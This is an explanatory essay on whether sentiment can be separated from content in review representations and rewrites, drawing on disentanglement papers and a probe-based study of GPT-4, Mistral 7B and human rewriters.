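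If X records only the topic and the sentiment, it carries 1.722 bits in the example, and an erased code can keep at most 0.722. One code that reaches this maximum is 1 for good food and bad service, and 0 for bad food and good service. It equals 1 in 80% of positive reviews and 80% of negative ones, so it hides the sentiment completely. It also equals 1 in 80% of food reviews and 80% of service reviews, so it hides the topic completely and can't help someone find reviews of the food, even though it keeps as much information as an erased code can.

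An eraser could instead keep the topic of every bad-food and good-service review, plus a random quarter of the rest, and blank out the topic of the others. Positive and negative reviews would then both show "food" 20% of the time, "service" 20% of the time and a blank 60% of the time, so the code would not reveal the sentiment. Only 40% of reviews would keep their topic.

### Asking for less than independence

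If perfect codes for topic and sentiment share information, a method that forces them to be independent must damage at least one of them. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (Funke, Vicol and colleagues, 2021) showed this with a linear model that estimates two properties from noisy measurements. The properties had a correlation of 0.8 in the training data and none in the test data. The table shows how much of the properties' variance each version of the model explained.

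| Training requirement | Correlated data | Uncorrelated data |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate predictions only | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| Independent codes | 69.8% | 65.0% |
| Codes independent once a property is known | 90.9% | 90.9% |

The model trained only for accuracy used each property to help predict the other, which stopped working when the correlation disappeared. Requiring full independence lowered accuracy both with and without the correlation. Requiring conditional independence lowered accuracy slightly on the correlated data, but accuracy did not drop further when the correlation changed.

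For reviews, conditional independence means that the content code and the attribute code don't help predict each other among reviews with the same topic, or among reviews with the same sentiment. Perfect codes for topic and sentiment satisfy this condition, although they share 0.278 bits over the whole collection. Almudévar and Ortega proposed a similar condition.

But the topic labels may be too coarse. Suppose half of the food reviews are about desserts, of which 95% are positive, and half are about soups, of which 65% are positive. Overall, 80% of the food reviews are still positive, but knowing the type of dish gives another 0.11 bits of information about sentiment, so a content code that records the dish violates the requirement. *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations* (Hu and Chen, 2026) proves that enforcing conditional independence in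 such cases makes at least one code lose information. The paper's method searches for the finer groups during training and requires independence only within each group. Across seven datasets, its accuracy was on average 7.8% higher than the best earlier method's.

Finer groups don't solve the problem entirely, because a detailed description of a meal often reveals whether the reviewer liked it. If the topic is "a waiter who laughed after spilling the soup", nearly every review is negative, and there is little variation in sentiment left to separate. The unavoidable overlap depends on how content is defined. It may be small if content means the general subject, but it can approach the full bit of sentiment information if content includes everything that happened.

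Another option is to store the shared information separately. *CAD-VAE* (2025) adds a third code for information relevant to both of two correlated attributes, so separating the attributes doesn't require discarding it. Developers of a program that must not use a protected attribute would still have to decide whether the program should read the third code.

Rewriting may need only independent control of sentiment and content. A correlation between topic and sentiment doesn't prevent this if the decoder sees enough examples of each combination. *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (2022) proposes a training goal weaker than statistical independence, in which every combination of values must be possible but the combinations needn't be equally common. Even this condition can fail when the content is detailed. For example, the data may contain no praise for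 a waiter who spilled the soup.

Wibisono and Wang's fourth loss encourages the same condition, and their simplest experiment shows how well training can separate sentiment from content when the two are independent in the text. They trained their method on the simple food and drink sentences they had used to test published style embeddings. Small neural networks then predicted sentiment from the content code with 53% accuracy and the type of item from the style code with 52%, where guessing gives 50%. They predicted sentiment from the style code and the type of item from the content code with 100% accuracy.

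These probes can detect patterns that a linear probe would miss, so this is good evidence that the method separated the two properties. But the sentences were unusually easy to divide. In "This tempeh is forgettable and lifeless", one word names the food and two others express the opinion. In real reviews, the description of a single event often conveys both content and sentiment.

### Rewriting reviews to hide their sentiment

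If sentiment can be separated from content in ordinary reviews, a rewriter should be able to remove the sentiment from the text itself. *Can Large Language Models (or Humans) Disentangle Text?* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 2,000 Amazon reviews of books, music, cameras, health products, DVDs and software. About half were positive, and the six categories were nearly equally common. The rewriter had to make the sentiment completely neutral and keep all other information.

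The study tested a January 2024 version of GPT-4 and the smaller Mistral 7B with three kinds of prompt. The first asked only for a paraphrase, to check what rewriting does by itself. The second asked for a neutral version and gave three examples. The third asked the model first to list the parts of the review that revealed the sentiment, and then to rewrite the review without them. Three people followed the same two steps on 152 reviews.

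To measure what was left, the researchers converted each text into the average of its token vectors from DistilBERT, a small language model. They trained new logistic regression probes on 80% of the rewritten reviews and tested them on the other 20%. One probe predicted sentiment, and another predicted product category, which stood in for the rest of the content. They also applied mean projection to the original reviews, removing the difference between the average positive and negative vectors. The margins in the table are 95% confidence intervals.

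| Rewriter | Method | Sentiment accuracy | Category accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 88.5% ± 3.5 | 94.6% ± 2.6 |
| Mistral 7B | Paraphrase | 89.1% ± 3.7 | 95.1% ± 2.4 |
| Mistral 7B | Examples | 87.7% ± 2.3 | 95.1% ± 1.5 |
| Mistral 7B | Two steps | 84.1% ± 3.9 | 95.3% ± 2.3 |
| GPT-4 | Paraphrase | 89.9% ± 3.4 | 95.1% ± 2.4 |
| GPT-4 | Examples | 82.4% ± 4.5 | 95.5% ± 2.4 |
| GPT-4 | Two steps | 75.7% ± 4.4 | 94.5% ± 2.3 |
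| People | Two steps | 80.0% ± 14.5 | 84.2% ± 16.5 |
| None | Mean projection | 52.4% ± 5.4 | 94.6% ± 2.6 |

GPT-4's best rewrites clearly hid some of the sentiment, but the probe kept about two thirds of its original advantage over guessing. Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues report that people sometimes struggled to identify the original sentiment in the strongest models' rewrites, even though the probes could often detect it.

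The result for people is much less certain. Its interval runs from 65.5% to 94.5%, which includes both GPT-4's best score and the score for the unedited reviews. With the same 80/20 split, the test set would have contained only about 30 reviews, so each one would change the accuracy by more than three points. The probe would also have been trained on about 120 reviews instead of 1,600. The smaller training set may be why the category score is also lower for people, since careful editors would have no obvious reason to hide whether a product was a camera. A fair comparison would need a score for the original versions of the same 152 reviews.

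Sentiment may be easier to separate from content inside a representation than in the text, but mean projection gives only limited evidence of this. It is designed to defeat linear probes like the one used here, and a nonlinear probe might still have found the sentiment. Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues also warn that an altered vector may not correspond to any real text, so the 52.4% result doesn't show that anyone could write a review with the same content and no sentiment. A linear probe also can't establish the opposing view of Yamshchikov and others, cited by Troiano and colleagues, that sentiment and content may be separable in a model's codes even if they aren't separable word by word.

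### Why the sentiment survived

Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues conclude that sentiment may be only partly separable from the rest of a review. Product category can't be the reason, because it was nearly independent of sentiment in their data. Perfect separation is possible on their two measures, since replacing each review with a sentence such as "This is a review of a camera" would hide the sentiment completely and reveal the category every time. Any limit must come from the more detailed information that the rewriters were asked to keep, which the category probe doesn't measure.

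One of GPT-4's rewrites shows the conflict. The original reviewer regretted buying a security program that slowed down the computer and wanted to return it. In the first step, GPT-4 correctly listed the wish to return the product as a sign of sentiment. In the second, it removed the regret and changed the slowdown to "changes in my computer's performance", but it kept the return, writing that the reviewer was "exploring options to return the product". Under the broad definition of content, no rewriter could satisfy both instructions, because keeping the return reveals the complaint and deleting it loses a fact about what the customer did.

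Other leftover sentiment may come from the rewriting models. Their instructions weren't strict, since one of the sample rewrites still describes two works as "great beading books". A model may also neutralise praise and complaints in different ways, for example by turning praise into a list of features and complaints into vague remarks about "changes". A probe trained on the rewrites could learn those differences even if the original opinions had been removed. More careful instructions or a better model could remove both kinds of clue without losing any facts.

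The experiment doesn't show how much each explanation contributes. Counting the facts in each rewrite would help. If the probe's accuracy fell only when facts such as the return disappeared, the overlap would come mainly from what the reviews report. If it fell while all the facts remained, that would mean the earlier rewrites were poor. For now, the result is moderate evidence that detailed content and sentiment are hard to separate in product reviews, but weak evidence about how well a better rewriter could separate them.

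There seems to be no published repeat with models from 2025 or 2026, so GPT-4's 75.7% doesn't show what current models can do. The closest recent comparison, *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026), tested a different attribute, using classifiers to identify writers' native languages from abstracts written in English. The classifiers were less accurate after rewriting by every model tested. On the oldest abstracts, F1 after rewriting was between 0.372 and 0.569, depending on the rewriter and the classifier, although the most distinctive traces of Chinese remained detectable.

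An author's native language usually affects the wording of an abstract more than its findings, so a model can remove many of the clues without omitting a result. But the classifiers were apparently trained on the original abstracts, and new ones trained on the rewrites might detect more of the remaining clues. A newer model might also remove more of the wording that reveals a reviewer's opinion, but it still couldn't hide the complaint without leaving out that the customer returned the product.
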